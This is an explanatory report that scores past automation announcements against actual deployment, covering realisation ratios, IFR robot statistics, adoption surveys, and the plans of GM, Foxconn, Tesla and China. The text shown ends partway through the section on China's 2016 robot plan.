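# How accurate announced automation plans have been as forecasts of deployment

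## What counts as an automation announcement and how deployment is measured

An automation announcement is a public statement by a company or government that a stated amount of automation will be in place, or that machines will have taken over a stated amount of work, by a stated time. Manufacturers have made these announcements about factory robots since the 1980s. Governments have made them about whole national industries, and technology companies have made them about driverless taxis and delivery drones. The newest announcements are about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

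Journalists, investors and politicians often quote these announcements as evidence of what will happen to jobs. When a company says it will install a large number of robots, they go straight to discussing the workers those robots will replace. Later counts of the robots actually installed, if anyone makes them, get far less attention.

An automation announcement is also a forecast that anyone can check once its date has passed. How much weight a new announcement deserves depends on the base rate, which is how often, or how fully, similar past announcements came true. Most of the disagreement is about which past announcements are similar enough to count. That set is called the reference class, and a claim about AI agents in call centres may look plausible or hopeless depending on whether the class contains welding robots, driverless taxis or office software. We can only check a forecast or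 calculate a base rate if we know what the speaker promised and what would count as delivery.

### Four statements with the same number in them

Take an invented plant that has 200 robots today. The number 1,000 could reach the newspapers in at least four ways.

- "Plants like this one will probably run about 1,000 robots in three years." This is a prediction. It says what the speaker thinks will happen, possibly through decisions that other people make.
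- "We will have 1,000 robots here in three years." This is a target. The speaker controls at least part of the outcome, and may also want to impress shareholders, motivate managers or put pressure on a union.
- "We will install up to 1,000 robots over three years, subject to demand." This is a conditional plan.
- "We have brought in 1,000 robots." This is a report of something already done, and it forecasts nothing.

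A headline can reduce all four to "plant to get 1,000 robots". To check any of them, a reader needs to find the quantity, unit, starting level and date.

The starting level is the easiest to overlook. "1,000 robots" might mean 1,000 in total or 1,000 on top of the existing 200. The unit can also be unclear, since companies use "robot" for welding arms, wheeled carts and software that fills in forms. The fair reading of "by 2030" is the last day of 2030, which gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt. "Within a few years" gives no date, so it is better to leave such a statement unscored than to make up a deadline.

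Predictions and targets convert fairly directly into forecasts once those four parts are known. They should still be labeled separately, because a company has more control over whether it meets its own target than a forecaster has over a market. "Up to" plans are harder to score because, taken literally, "up to 1,000" is true even if the plant installs no robots. But people repeat the ceiling, and anyone trying to predict the effect on jobs needs to know how often companies reach it. It makes sense to score these plans against the ceiling and label them as conditional, so that a base rate can include or exclude them. The same treatment suits plans that depend on a subsidy or a regulator's approval, since the robots can go uninstalled without the speaker having broken a promise.

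Deployment here means regular productive use of machines or software, as opposed to ordering, piloting or demonstrating them. A report of automation already carried out can supply the starting level for the next forecast or the result of the last one, but it needs to be checked separately, because machines described as "brought in" may still be in crates.

### Scoring a plan

Two numbers describe how a plan turned out. The first is the realisation ratio, the increase delivered by the deadline divided by the increase promised:

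realisation ratio = (delivered − starting level) / (promised − starting level)

A ratio of 100% means that the company met its plan. Suppose a company has 200 robots at a plant and announces that it will have 1,000 in three years. If it has 400 by then, it has added 200 of the 800 robots it planned to add, so the ratio is 200/800, or 25%.

Dividing 400 by 1,000 would have given 40%, which overstates how much of the plan was carried out because it counts robots installed before the announcement. The error grows with the starting level. If a company has 900 robots at a plant, announces a target of 1,000 and adds none, this method gives 90%, while dividing the robots added by the planned increase correctly gives 0%.

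The ratio can exceed 100% if a company overdelivers and fall below zero if it ends with fewer machines than it started with. It also works for promised reductions. A firm that plans to go from 5,000 staff to 3,000 but still has 4,500 at the deadline has made 500 of 2,000 cuts, or 25%. The ratio can mislead when the promised increase is small. A plant that promises to go from 980 robots to 1,000 and reaches 1,040 scores 300%, largely because it promised only 20 more robots. Scores like this can distort an average over many plans, but would not distort a median. The ratio also doesn't separate the plan's effect from what would have happened anyway, so if a plant was already adding 50 robots a year, those count toward its score too.

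The second number is slippage, the time between the promised date and the date when the company reached the promised amount. If the invented plant planned to have 1,000 robots in three years but took nine, its slippage is six years. Together, the two scores show that the plan was right about the number of robots but wrong about the timing. A welder who was five years from retirement when the plan was announced would retire before all the robots arrived. If a company never reaches its number, slippage has no final value, only a minimum that grows over time ("at least seven years so far"). A record that omits such cases will make late plans look better than they are.

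### Machines and jobs need separate scores

Announcements often pair a number of machines with a number of jobs, as if one could be calculated from the other. Suppose a plant with 3,000 employees says that 800 new robots will take over 600 of their jobs. Three years later it has 200 new robots, orders have collapsed, and management has laid off 600 people. Job cuts have reached 100% of the forecast and robot installations 25%. Anybody who looked only at the payroll would conclude that the plant had automated on schedule, even though a recession caused the layoffs.

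Conversely, the plant could install all 800 robots, lower its costs enough to win new orders, and hire 200 people to fill them. The machine forecast would then score 100%, and the job forecast would score below zero.

Converting one count into the other requires an assumption about how many workers one machine replaces, which an announcement may not state. This assumption is harder to see in claims about software. When a company says that a program does the work of 300 people, it has calculated an equivalent, probably from the number of tasks and the time a person takes on each. The figure could be correct whether 300 people left, nobody left, or the company never employed 300 people for that work. The claim about work and the claim about payroll therefore each need their own quantity, starting level and date.

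### How the robot industry counts robots

The standard counts of factory robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit body whose members include robot makers, national robotics associations and research institutes. The federation's yearly statistical report, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), describes the method. Most major suppliers tell the IFR how many robots they have sold, by country, industry and use. Suppliers that are members must report. National associations send in their own data, which the IFR uses to check the suppliers' figures and to fill in for companies that don't report.

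The basic figure is annual installations, the number of new industrial robots that users put into service in a year. It was 542,076 in 2024 and passed 600,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release of September 2026. The IFR aims to count each robot when it starts work at the customer's site, but it also accepts shipment figures. A shipped robot may spend months in transit, in a warehouse or with a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production cells. A reseller may also export it without the maker's knowledge, so that it is counted in the wrong country. These problems hardly matter for a world figure, but they could matter for a national plan with a December deadline.

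The IFR calculates operational stock, the number of industrial robots in use at the end of a year, rather than counting robots. Müller explains that the IFR assumes every robot works for exactly 12 years, so the stock is the sum of the last 12 years of installations. (Japan's robot association calculates its own figure.) Installations from 2013 to 2024 add up to about 4.72 million, close to the stock of 4.66 million that the IFR reported for 2024.

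The stock figure assumes that every robot stays in use for 12 years, so a factory that unplugs its robots after two disappointing years still contributes them to the stock for another ten. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. A pilot study that the IFR ran in 2000 with the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe suggested that the average might be nearer 15 years. But tax rules in Germany and the United States write robots off over five or six years, and Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five. If every robot lasted only five years, the 2024 stock would be about 2.55 million, little more than half the official figure. Nobody thinks five years is right for the big arms in car plants, but nobody has counted the robots in use, and Müller says a comprehensive count is not feasible for the foreseeable future. Installation figures are more reliable,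 so a plan to buy a certain number of robots is easier to check than a plan to have a certain number in operation.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Governments like it as a target because it allows comparison between countries of different sizes. It is subject to all the uncertainty in the robot stock, plus uncertainty about the number of employees, for which good data arrive years late. The IFR first gave the world average for 2024 as 177, but a later release gave it as 132. In November 2026 the IFR announced a new peak of 152 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Comparing the first figure with the last would wrongly suggest that robot density had fallen.

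The same thing happened on a smaller scale in South Korea, the most robot-dense country, whose published density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 between those last two releases. Under the 12-year rule its stock should have grown, because the 30,000 robots it installed in 2025 outnumber the roughly 21,000 from 2013 that dropped out of the sum. The fall must therefore come from the employment figure or some other revision. China's density fell much further, from 470 in an IFR release published on Business Wire as *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* to 166 a year later, after the country's statistics bureau updated its labour data.

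Robot density can also rise because employment falls, which matters when using it to judge whether automation promises were kept. A country with 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees would reach 200 without adding any robots if it lost a quarter of its manufacturing jobs.

### What the robot counts leave out

The IFR defines industrial robots more narrowly than everyday usage does, as automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulators that move in at least three axes and can switch to a different application. The definition covers the familiar factory arm but excludes equipment that belongs to one special machine. Müller's examples of excluded equipment include devices that load machine tools, dedicated circuit-board assemblers, and automated storage and retrieval systems. An electronics firm could therefore replace half its assembly workers with circuit-board machines without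 adding to its country's robot count.

Robot statistics also leave out much of what is now called automation. A slide in the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2024* (2024) lists software (including AI and the bots that automate office routines), remote-controlled drones, voice assistants and autonomous cars as things that are not robots. These exclusions follow from whom the federation represents. For instance, it treats self-driving passenger vehicles as the car industry's business. The best statistics in the field can therefore test promises about factory arms, but not about driverless taxis or AI agents.

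Even for factories, IFR data can't show what a single company did. The IFR withholds any data point based on fewer than four companies, to protect its members' secrets and comply with antitrust law. Checking one firm's plan therefore requires information from the firm's filings, regulators, or reporters who visit the plant. The firm's own account is the weakest of these sources when the firm also made the promise.

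The IFR surveys service robots separately from industrial robots. It defines them broadly as machines with some autonomy that perform useful tasks for people or equipment, and some of them work inside factories. They include wheeled carriers that move goods around warehouses, hospital delivery robots, floor cleaners and milking machines. A wheeled carrier with an arm on top counts twice, the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The service robot survey is much less complete than the industrial one. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) report in the service robot volume of *World Robotics 2025* that the IFR knew of 944 producers and had data on 294 of them, 51 of which had yet to sell anything. They don't scale the sample up to the industry, so the totals are minimums. Because the sample includes different companies each year, *World Robotics 2025* "strongly discourages"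 combining successive editions into a time series.

Sales totals from different editions of *World Robotics* are not directly comparable because the sample changes. The 2024 edition put sales of professional service robots in 2023 at 205,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put 2024 sales at a little over 199,000 and reported growth of 9%. The lower total and the growth rate can both be correct, because the rate compares two years within the newer sample, which implies sales of about 183,000 in 2023. For household robots, the total rose from 4.1 million in one edition to 20.1 million in the next, while reported growth was 11%. A journalist comparing the two totals could write in good faith that sales had multiplied by five.

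### Asking the users

Robot counts come from sellers, while adoption surveys ask firms or workers whether they use a technology. The adoption rate is the share who say yes. Surveys are the only practical way to measure the spread of software, which isn't shipped in countable units, and they also capture small users that supplier data lump together. A technology has no single adoption rate, because the result depends on whom the survey counts and how.

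Measured adoption depends most on whether firms are weighted equally or by employment. Suppose that 95 firms have 10 workers each, five have 200 each, and two of the large firms use robots. Only 2% of firms have adopted robots, but those two firms employ 400 of the 1,950 workers, so adoption weighted by employment is about 21%.

Real data on robots show the same pattern. In the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, a large survey of American companies, only a few percent of firms reported using robots, but these were disproportionately large firms, and their share of workers was several times higher. Müller likewise describes the share of companies with robots as still rather small, at a time when factories are installing more than half a million robots a year. Advocates can make automation look barely started by quoting the share of firms, or widespread by quoting the share of workers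 or the number of installations.

The employment-weighted rate is also easy to misread. It counts every worker at a firm with robots equally, including those who may never go near one, such as an accountant at a car plant. A rate of 21% therefore means that 21% of workers are at firms with robots, not that robots have taken over 21% of jobs or tasks.

A yes-or-no question about whether a firm or worker uses a technology doesn't measure how much they use it. A bakery with one arm that stacks boxes and a car plant with 2,000 welding robots both answer "yes", as do an employee who asked a chatbot one question last spring and a colleague who works with it all day. Any-use rates climb quickly for technology that is cheap to try, especially software. Measures of intensity, such as daily use or the share of tasks or hours involved, are usually far lower, and they are the ones that bear on jobs.

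Small changes in a questionnaire can also shift the result, such as whether it asks about the past two weeks or the past year, and whether it counts trials. The choice of respondent matters too, because the owner of a ten-person firm knows what happens on the shop floor, while somebody at a conglomerate's head office may be guessing. Workers sometimes use tools that their employers don't know about, so surveys of workers and surveys of firms can disagree about the same workplace. A question about technology used "in producing goods or services" will miss a firm that uses it only for invoices, while a question about any business function would catch it. The Census Bureau's question about AI use is also sensitive to this choice of words.

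## Factory robots promised by General Motors, Foxconn and Tesla

In April 1982 General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, held a robotics display at its technical centre. It gave the number of robots the company had used in 1980 and the numbers it planned to use in 1983, 1985, 1988 and 1990, which makes the plan easier to check than most automation announcements. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) reprinted the figures. Hunt and Hunt were economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation in Michigan, the state that expected to lose the most jobs to robots.

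### GM's 14,000 robots

GM had 302 robots in 1980. It planned to have 2,300 in 1983, 5,000 in 1985, 10,000 in 1988 and 14,000 in 1990, or 47% growth a year for ten years. By April 1982 it reported 1,758, so the 1983 target looked easy to reach, although that count included robots that had been delivered but weren't yet running.

GM planned to install 64% of its robots in the last five years of the plan, including 3,800 of the 5,000 assembly robots it expected to have by 1990. In 1980, only 17 of its 302 robots did assembly work. Welding and painting robots already worked well, but assembly robots existed mostly in laboratories and pilot projects. Hunt and Hunt thought that using large numbers of them would require better technology, rearranged factories, or both.

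For a while the plan looked too cautious. In 1985 Richard Beecher, who coordinated GM's robot purchases, said the company expected to have about 10,000 robots "in its plants or on order" by the end of the year, twice the milestone. He added that GM had raised an earlier estimate of 20,000 robots by 1990. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times article *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*.

Many of the 10,000 robots probably hadn't arrived, though GM may well have met its milestone of 5,000 in 1985. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987) gives a total of 14,550 robots in the entire United States in 1984 and 20,000 in 1985. GM's main supplier, GMF Robotics, a joint venture between GM and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, sold 1,208 robots to all its customers in 1984.

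Robot sales then flattened in 1986, and some observers expected them to drop by as much as 30% in 1987, according to *Robots* (1987), a Chicago Fed newsletter. It attributed the slowdown to cuts in capital spending by carmakers that were struggling to get the new machines working. GMF lost $90 million in orders from carmakers. Its sales fell to $103 million in 1987, about the same as in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991).

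In 1985 GMF's president, Eric Mittelstadt, gave a long-range goal of $500 million in sales by 1990. Sales that year were $223 million, a record for the company. Measured from 1984 sales of $102.8 million, GMF achieved about 30% of the growth needed to reach its goal (the realisation ratio).

It is harder to establish how many robots GM itself was running in 1990, but the national count offers a rough check. The United States had about 37,000 robots in September 1991. The 14,000 that GM forecast in 1982 would have been 38% of that total, a large but conceivable share for the country's biggest buyer. The more than 20,000 in its revised 1985 plan would have been over half. GM probably missed the first figure and almost certainly missed the second. The later forecast was worse, even though GM had more experience and more robots in use when it made it.

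### What the money bought

The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of GM's modernisation at $40 billion to $45 billion and says that most of the capital spending went on factory automation. Robots were only a small part of the total. In 1982 two consultants, William Tanner and William Adolfson, estimated typical robot costs for the US Department of Transportation. A single robot tending a machine cost $125,000 installed, and a welding system with 12 robots cost $2.5 million, or about $208,000 per robot. At those prices, 14,000 robots would have cost between $1.75 billion and $2.9 billion. The rest went on other automation, computer systems, buildings and new car models. GM's former finance chief, F. Alan Smith, described the $45 billion simply as spending on the automotive business.

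Smith also pointed out in 1986 that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend over the next few years would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan.

GM got very little for its spending. Internal reports in 1985 showed that the Japanese cost advantage hadn't changed after four years of heavy investment. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, against 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. That comparison is unfair to GM, which made over two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought far more of its parts from suppliers. But Tuck also cites Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan's finding that GM's plant productivity declined from 1984 to 1991, when the new machines should have been raising it. GM's share of the American car market fell from 48% to 36% under Roger Smith, the chief executive behind the strategy.

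### Hamtramck

GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry parts and car bodies), according to University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. In her book *Rude Awakening*, as retold in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005), the analyst Maryann Keller described seeing painting robots spray each other, technicians spend hours hunting for software faults while the line stood still, and computers send instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half its capacity, according to press reports of the time cited in University of Texas at Austin's *Results*.

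These failures are understandable because a robot arm of that period mostly repeated a stored path. If a cart broke down or brought the wrong vehicle body, a person would have stopped, but the arm kept spraying paint wherever the nozzle pointed.

Even reliable robots can also stop a line often if there are enough of them. Suppose a line has 260 robots, each working 99.9% of the time, and stops whenever any one of them stops. The line then runs about 77% of the time (0.999^260). If each robot works 99.5% of the time, the line runs only 27% of the time. Real plants reduce these losses with spare stations and stocks of half-finished cars between sections, but a plant that starts up with hundreds of new machines will have to deal with all of their faults at the same time.

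Most of the money went to integration, the work of fitting a robot into a production process. In Tanner and Adolfson's estimates, the robot was 44% of the cost of the single installation and 34% of the cost of the welding system. The rest covered design, tooling, conveyors, controls, safety barriers, training and lost production during start-up. In the Los Angeles Times article *Robots May Be Best Persons for Job* (1991), the head of a subsidiary of GMFanuc, as GMF was by then called, said the robot was sometimes only 10% of the cost of a system. Cheaper robots therefore saved buyers less than they expected. If the robot is a third of the total cost, halving its price cuts the total by a sixth.

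Hamtramck did recover. Defects per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991, and productivity rose by 65%. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, said that output and efficiency improved when the plant removed the unproved and misapplied technology, but he gave more of the credit to involving the employees. Charles McElyea, a factory automation engineer whom Tuck quotes, said that without a prepared workforce "all you can do is to automate confusion". *Failure Reasons*, from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that an old GM plant in Fremont, California, run by Toyota's managers as a joint venture called NUMMI, matched the productivity of GM's high-tech factories without heavy automation. Toyota simplified job categories, organised workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a fault.

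The Chicago Fed thought that American robot makers had made their products too complex and expensive by trying to imitate human workers. Some of the makers replied that manufacturers had been too timid, but that explanation doesn't fit the facts at GM.

### How many robots America was supposed to have by 1990

GM's plan influenced national forecasts because GM bought so many of the robots. Magazines were full of talk of a robot revolution, and Hunt and Hunt wrote to calm people down. One widely quoted forecast was that 1.5 million robot technicians would be working in the United States by 1990. Another was that 800,000 people would be building robots, more than the whole American motor industry then employed.

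Hunt and Hunt forecast that the United States would have 50,000 to 100,000 robots by the end of 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982. They called the lower figure a minimum and were reasonably confident that the total would not exceed the upper one, which was about where most rival forecasts began. They gave a range because robot numbers were compounding from a small base, so growth of 30% a year would produce about 55,000 robots and growth of 40% about 100,000.

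The robot industry's trade association counted 37,000 robots in September 1991, which slightly overstates the total at the end of 1990. From a common starting level of 7,000, the country had added 30,000 robots.

| Forecaster | US robots forecast for 1990 | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 70%–32% |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 44%–32% |
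| Paul Aron, securities analyst | 94,000–95,000 | 34% |
| Laura Conigliaro, securities analyst | 122,000 | 26% |
| Expert panel, University of Michigan | 150,000 | 21% |
| Joseph Engelberger, robot manufacturer | 150,000 | 21% |

Even the low end of the most cautious forecast in the table was too high. The ranking is roughly what one would expect from the forecasters' commercial interests. The academics, who had nothing to sell, came closest, and the man who ran the country's leading robot company was among the furthest off. But interest doesn't explain everything, since the trade association did better than the analysts.

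In 1985, Hunt and Hunt's forecast looked too low. Tani counted 20,000 robots that year, while the top of their range, 40% annual growth from 1982, would have given just under 19,000. The stock then grew by only about 3,000 robots a year until 1991.

Hunt and Hunt had listed good reasons for caution. Firms lacked engineers who understood robots, an installation was a big financial commitment, managers would have to rethink whole factories, and small firms wouldn't take the risk. They also worried about slow economic growth, but the economy grew by around 4% a year from 1983 to 1990, faster than the 3.5% in their high-growth scenario. Robot numbers still fell short of their low-growth forecast, which suggests that the difficulties inside the factory mattered more than the state of the economy.

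Hunt and Hunt's forecast for the car industry shows how corporate announcements get into independent forecasts. The carmakers' announced plans added up to nearly 20,000 robots by 1990, and Hunt and Hunt forecast 15,000 to 25,000, which is that total plus or minus about a quarter. They trusted this forecast more than their forecast for the rest of manufacturing because the carmakers had experience with robots and had published their plans. Then GM cancelled its orders, and several large companies left the robot business. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the industry's trade association in 1983, told LaWell (2017), in *That Was Then*, that robot use did not reach the levels people had expected in the early 1980s until 2005. He gave no figures, but his account implies a delay of about two decades.

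### Jobs at the same plant, forty years later

Hunt and Hunt expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 American jobs by 1990, or two jobs for each robot. They were counting tasks that people would no longer do, and they expected normal turnover to absorb most of the loss. They also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs. The prediction that 800,000 people would build robots was far too high. The US robot industry employed 1,345 people in 1989, down from 1,440 in 1985, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. One reason is that the country was by then importing most of its robots.

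The figure of two jobs per robot is useful for considering a current dispute at GM's Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, which builds electric vehicles. In 2026 GM installed collaborative robots, which are designed to work next to people, at the plant after laying off 1,000 workers there, according to the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*. Union officials linked the layoffs to the robots. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, disputes this in *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* (2026). It argues that GM cut electric vehicle production because demand was weak, and that a robot that takes over some tasks doesn't replace a worker who does many others.

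ITIF has an interest in this conclusion, but the numbers support it. For 50 robots to replace 1,000 workers, each would have to replace 20, ten times the 1983 estimate, and these robots are there to assist people. GM says they will improve ergonomics. The layoffs don't show whether the union is right to worry about what a larger number of robots might do later.

### Foxconn's million robots

How far GM's plan overshot is debatable, but Foxconn's was too high by a factor of about 30. Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, is a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones and other electronics. In July 2011 Terry Gou, who ran the company, said that it would go from 10,000 robots to 300,000 in 2012 and 1 million by 2014.

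At the time, the Christian Science Monitor's *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* compared the plan with the IFR's counts of 52,290 industrial robots in all of China and 1,035,016 in the world. Gou's plan would have roughly doubled the world's stock of robots within one company. Factories worldwide installed more than 550,000 robots from 2012 to 2014, and Foxconn would have needed almost twice that many. It intended to build the robots itself, but it would still have needed the capacity to make them.

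The number of jobs was just as strange. Foxconn said that robots would replace 500,000 workers, within three years according to *Foxconn to build 'an empire of robots'* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) or three to five according to the Monitor. The plan therefore called for two robots to replace each worker, whereas Hunt and Hunt had assumed that each robot would replace two workers. Foxconn's robots were smaller than the arms in a car plant, and its lines ran around the clock, so each robot would probably have had to replace more than half a worker for the plan to make money.

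A rough cost estimate makes Foxconn's plan look worse. In ÉTS's *The truth about Foxconn's Foxbot industrial robots*, Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor in Montreal, gives a price of $20,000 to $25,000 for Foxconn's own robot, the Foxbot. A million of them would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. If the robot was 40% of the installed cost, about the most Hunt and Hunt allowed for, the total would be $50 billion to $62.5 billion, or at least $100,000 for each job replaced. Those jobs paid a few thousand dollars a year, and American firms in the early 1980s wanted a robot to pay for itself in two or three years.

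Staffing would have been another obstacle. Ren Luo, a robotics researcher in Taiwan, said in NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots* that each robot needed at least ten engineers, so Foxconn would have to find ten million for its million robots. That is surely too many. Hunt and Hunt's forecast works out at 0.64 new jobs per robot, counting the people who build and maintain them. Even at that rate, Foxconn would have needed more than 600,000 technical staff, more than the number of workers it hoped to replace. Bonev found a more modest effort under way. Foxconn had chosen 28 technical schools to teach about its robots, and two teachers from one of them had taken a two-week course.

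By September 2012, according to Chinese reports that Bonev cites, Foxconn had built 30,000 robots. Against the promise of 300,000 for that year, the realisation ratio is 20,000/290,000, or 7%. At the end of 2016 the company had about 40,000 Foxbots in use, as Morris (2016), in *iPhone Manufacturer Foxconn Aims for Full Automation of Chinese Factories*, reported. Against the million the ratio is:

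(40,000 − 10,000) / (1,000,000 − 10,000) = 3%

Foxconn reached that 3% two years after the deadline, so the ratio at the deadline was probably between 2% and 3%. It had been adding about 6,000 robots a year, and at that pace the remaining 960,000 would take 160 years.

### Did Foxconn mean something else by "robot"?

Foxconn's score should be higher if Gou's million included automated equipment that the IFR doesn't count as robots, such as circuit-board machines. The company owned a great deal of this equipment, and some analysts said in 2011 that Foxconn would concentrate on it.

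Definitions can change a count this much. Japan's robot association used to include manipulators that a person operates by hand and machines that repeat one fixed sequence, and Tani had to remove them before comparing Japan with other countries. But a wider definition doesn't make Gou's forecast accurate. To reach even 50% of the promised increase, Foxconn would have needed about 465,000 other machines on top of its 40,000 robots. The starting level would also have to include every machine of the wider kind that Foxconn already owned in 2011, because the 10,000 in the announcement included only robots. Otherwise, most of the promised increase would come from changing the definition.

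### Foxconn's later promises

In 2015 Gou set a new target, saying that robots would do 70% of the company's assembly-line work within three years. A few months later he corrected this to 30% in five years, and 30% by 2020 became the goal for the Chinese factories. Neither target can be checked against results, because it isn't clear whether the percentage refers to production lines, tasks, working hours or value. A company that automates the easiest 30% of steps on every line could report success while employing nearly as many people as before.

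Foxconn described three stages of automation. In the first, robots help workers at their stations. In the second, production lines run without workers, and Morris reports that Foxconn had some of these lines in Chengdu, Chongqing and Zhengzhou by 2016. In the third, a whole factory runs with a handful of staff.

The best-known claim about Foxconn's automation, that robots replaced 60,000 workers at a single factory in 2016, came from a local government official. Even if all of Foxconn's 40,000 robots had been in that factory, each would have had to replace one and a half workers, three times what the 2011 plan assumed. The robots were spread over many plants, so the real figure would have to be much higher. The job cuts may be real, but there were too few robots to explain them. Other machines must have done some of the work, or Foxconn didn't replace people who left, or the factory had fewer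 orders. iPhone sales fell that year for the first time.

Foxconn's total staff has fallen too, from 1.2 million in 2011 to well under a million by the early 2020s. In that time the company also lost some assembly orders to Chinese rivals and moved work to other countries, so the decline does not measure the effect of its robots.

In 2025 Foxconn said it would put humanoid robots to work making AI servers at its plant in Houston, Texas, in the first half of 2026. It did not say how many, so the share of promised robots deployed cannot be calculated.

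### Why phones are harder than car bodies

Foxconn had money, engineers and a strong motive, but it still fell 97% short, partly because of what it makes. A car body stays in production for years, so a welding robot can keep repeating the same spots. A phone may change every year, and each new model needs new grippers, fixtures and programs. In Tanner and Adolfson's estimates, these costs were larger than the cost of the robot. If an installation takes three years to pay for itself and the phone is made for only one, the company has to pay for much of the integration three times.

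Phones also contain parts that are awkward for robots to handle, such as thin cables, adhesive films and tiny screws. A steel panel keeps its shape when a robot picks it up, but a ribbon cable bends differently each time, so the robot has to locate the cable's end and detect whether it has clicked into its socket. People do this without thinking. Hunt and Hunt described a simpler version of the problem in 1983, warning that an assembly robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day.

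Low wages made all of this matter more. The Commerce Department gave cheap and plentiful labour as a main reason American factories had been slower to adopt robots than Japanese or Swedish ones. Chinese labour in 2011 was cheaper still. Foxconn wanted robots because wages in China were rising, but those wages were still low.

### Tesla's Model 3

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla, wanted the same kind of factory as Roger Smith. The consultants Harbour and Schmidt wrote in *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots* (2018) that both men talked about "lights-out" factories, which have so few people that they don't need lighting. Harbour and Schmidt thought that carmakers could no longer get large savings from automation alone.

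Musk gave no number of robots for the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, so his plan has no realisation ratio for machines. He did promise that Tesla would build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, which heavy automation was supposed to make possible. Tesla built 793 in the last seven working days of the year, or 16% of the target. It reached 5,000 in the last week of June 2018, a slippage of six months.

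A six-month delay is short compared with the others in this section, but Tesla reached its output target partly by removing automation. It took out a complicated network of conveyors meant to bring parts to the line, and put up a large tent beside the factory for a simpler assembly line that relied much more on people. In April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated." The output target was a misleading guide to automation, because production rose as Tesla removed some of its machines.

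One of Tesla's failed machines was meant to lay glass-fibre mats on top of the battery pack. Its gripper couldn't reliably pick them up because the fluffy mats had no firm edge and didn't keep their shape. Tesla gave the job to people, then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them. It had spent time and money automating an unnecessary step. Toyota's engineers, by contrast, tend to improve a process by hand before they automate it.

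### Optimus

Tesla's next robot plan was for a humanoid called Optimus. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 of them that year. He said it would probably fall short of that but would make several thousand, and he was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. In March he spoke of building about 5,000.

That target is hedged, and it mixes robots built with robots at work. In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla wasn't using it in its factories in any material way. The number of robots at regular work was close to zero both at the start and a year later. Against the lower promise of several thousand, the realisation ratio is about 0%, however many Tesla built.

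In the same month, Tesla said it would end production of two older car models at its Fremont factory, which once housed NUMMI, and use the space to build Optimus robots. The line would start before the end of 2026 and eventually have the capacity to make a million robots a year. Gou's figure was also a million, but Tesla's is a production capacity. A factory that can make a million robots may make very few, and those it does make may be used for demonstrations or to collect training data.

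The technical difficulty has also shifted from handling misplaced cars to building a capable hand. GM's robots couldn't cope when a car was in the wrong place, but cameras and better software have greatly reduced that problem. Musk has said that the hand and forearm are among the hardest parts of Optimus to engineer. Humanoids are promoted as able to use tools and workstations designed for people, which would remove much of the integration cost that made the earlier plans fail. That works only if the hand can do the job as fast as the person who used to do it. Otherwise the factory has to redesign the station for the robot and pay for fixtures again.

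## National robot plans in China, Japan and South Korea

Unlike GM, Foxconn and Tesla, a government that sets a robot target is making a promise about other people's factories. It can subsidize purchases, lend money to robot makers and pressure state-owned firms, but thousands of managers decide whether to buy. China's record is still much better than Foxconn's, though how much better depends on whose robots and which workers one counts. Japan and South Korea fell well short of their targets.

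### What China promised for 2020

In April 2016 China's industry ministry and two other government bodies published a five-year plan for the robot industry. DGI's *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development*, a 2016 report written for a US congressional commission, counts at least six major state plans since 2006 with targets for industrial robots. The April 2016 plan projected that production would triple in five years. USITO's *MIIT Plan Aims to Triple Robotics Production in Three Years* gives the correct period in its text but not in its headline.

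The plan's two main targets for 2020 were 150 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees and production of 100,000 industrial robots a year. Meeting the density target would move China from 28th place in the world into the top ten, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Seeking to Join the Top 10 Robotics Nations by 2020* (2016).

China's target of 100,000 robots was published in three versions. China Daily (2017) described an annual output of more than 100,000 industrial robots, over half of them articulated (arms with rotating joints). The IFR's release described sales of 100,000 domestically produced robots. The Chinese text of the plan specified own-brand robots, meaning robots from Chinese companies, and called for at least 50,000 of them to have six or more axes. A robot that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB builds in Shanghai counts under China Daily's wording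 but not under the plan's.

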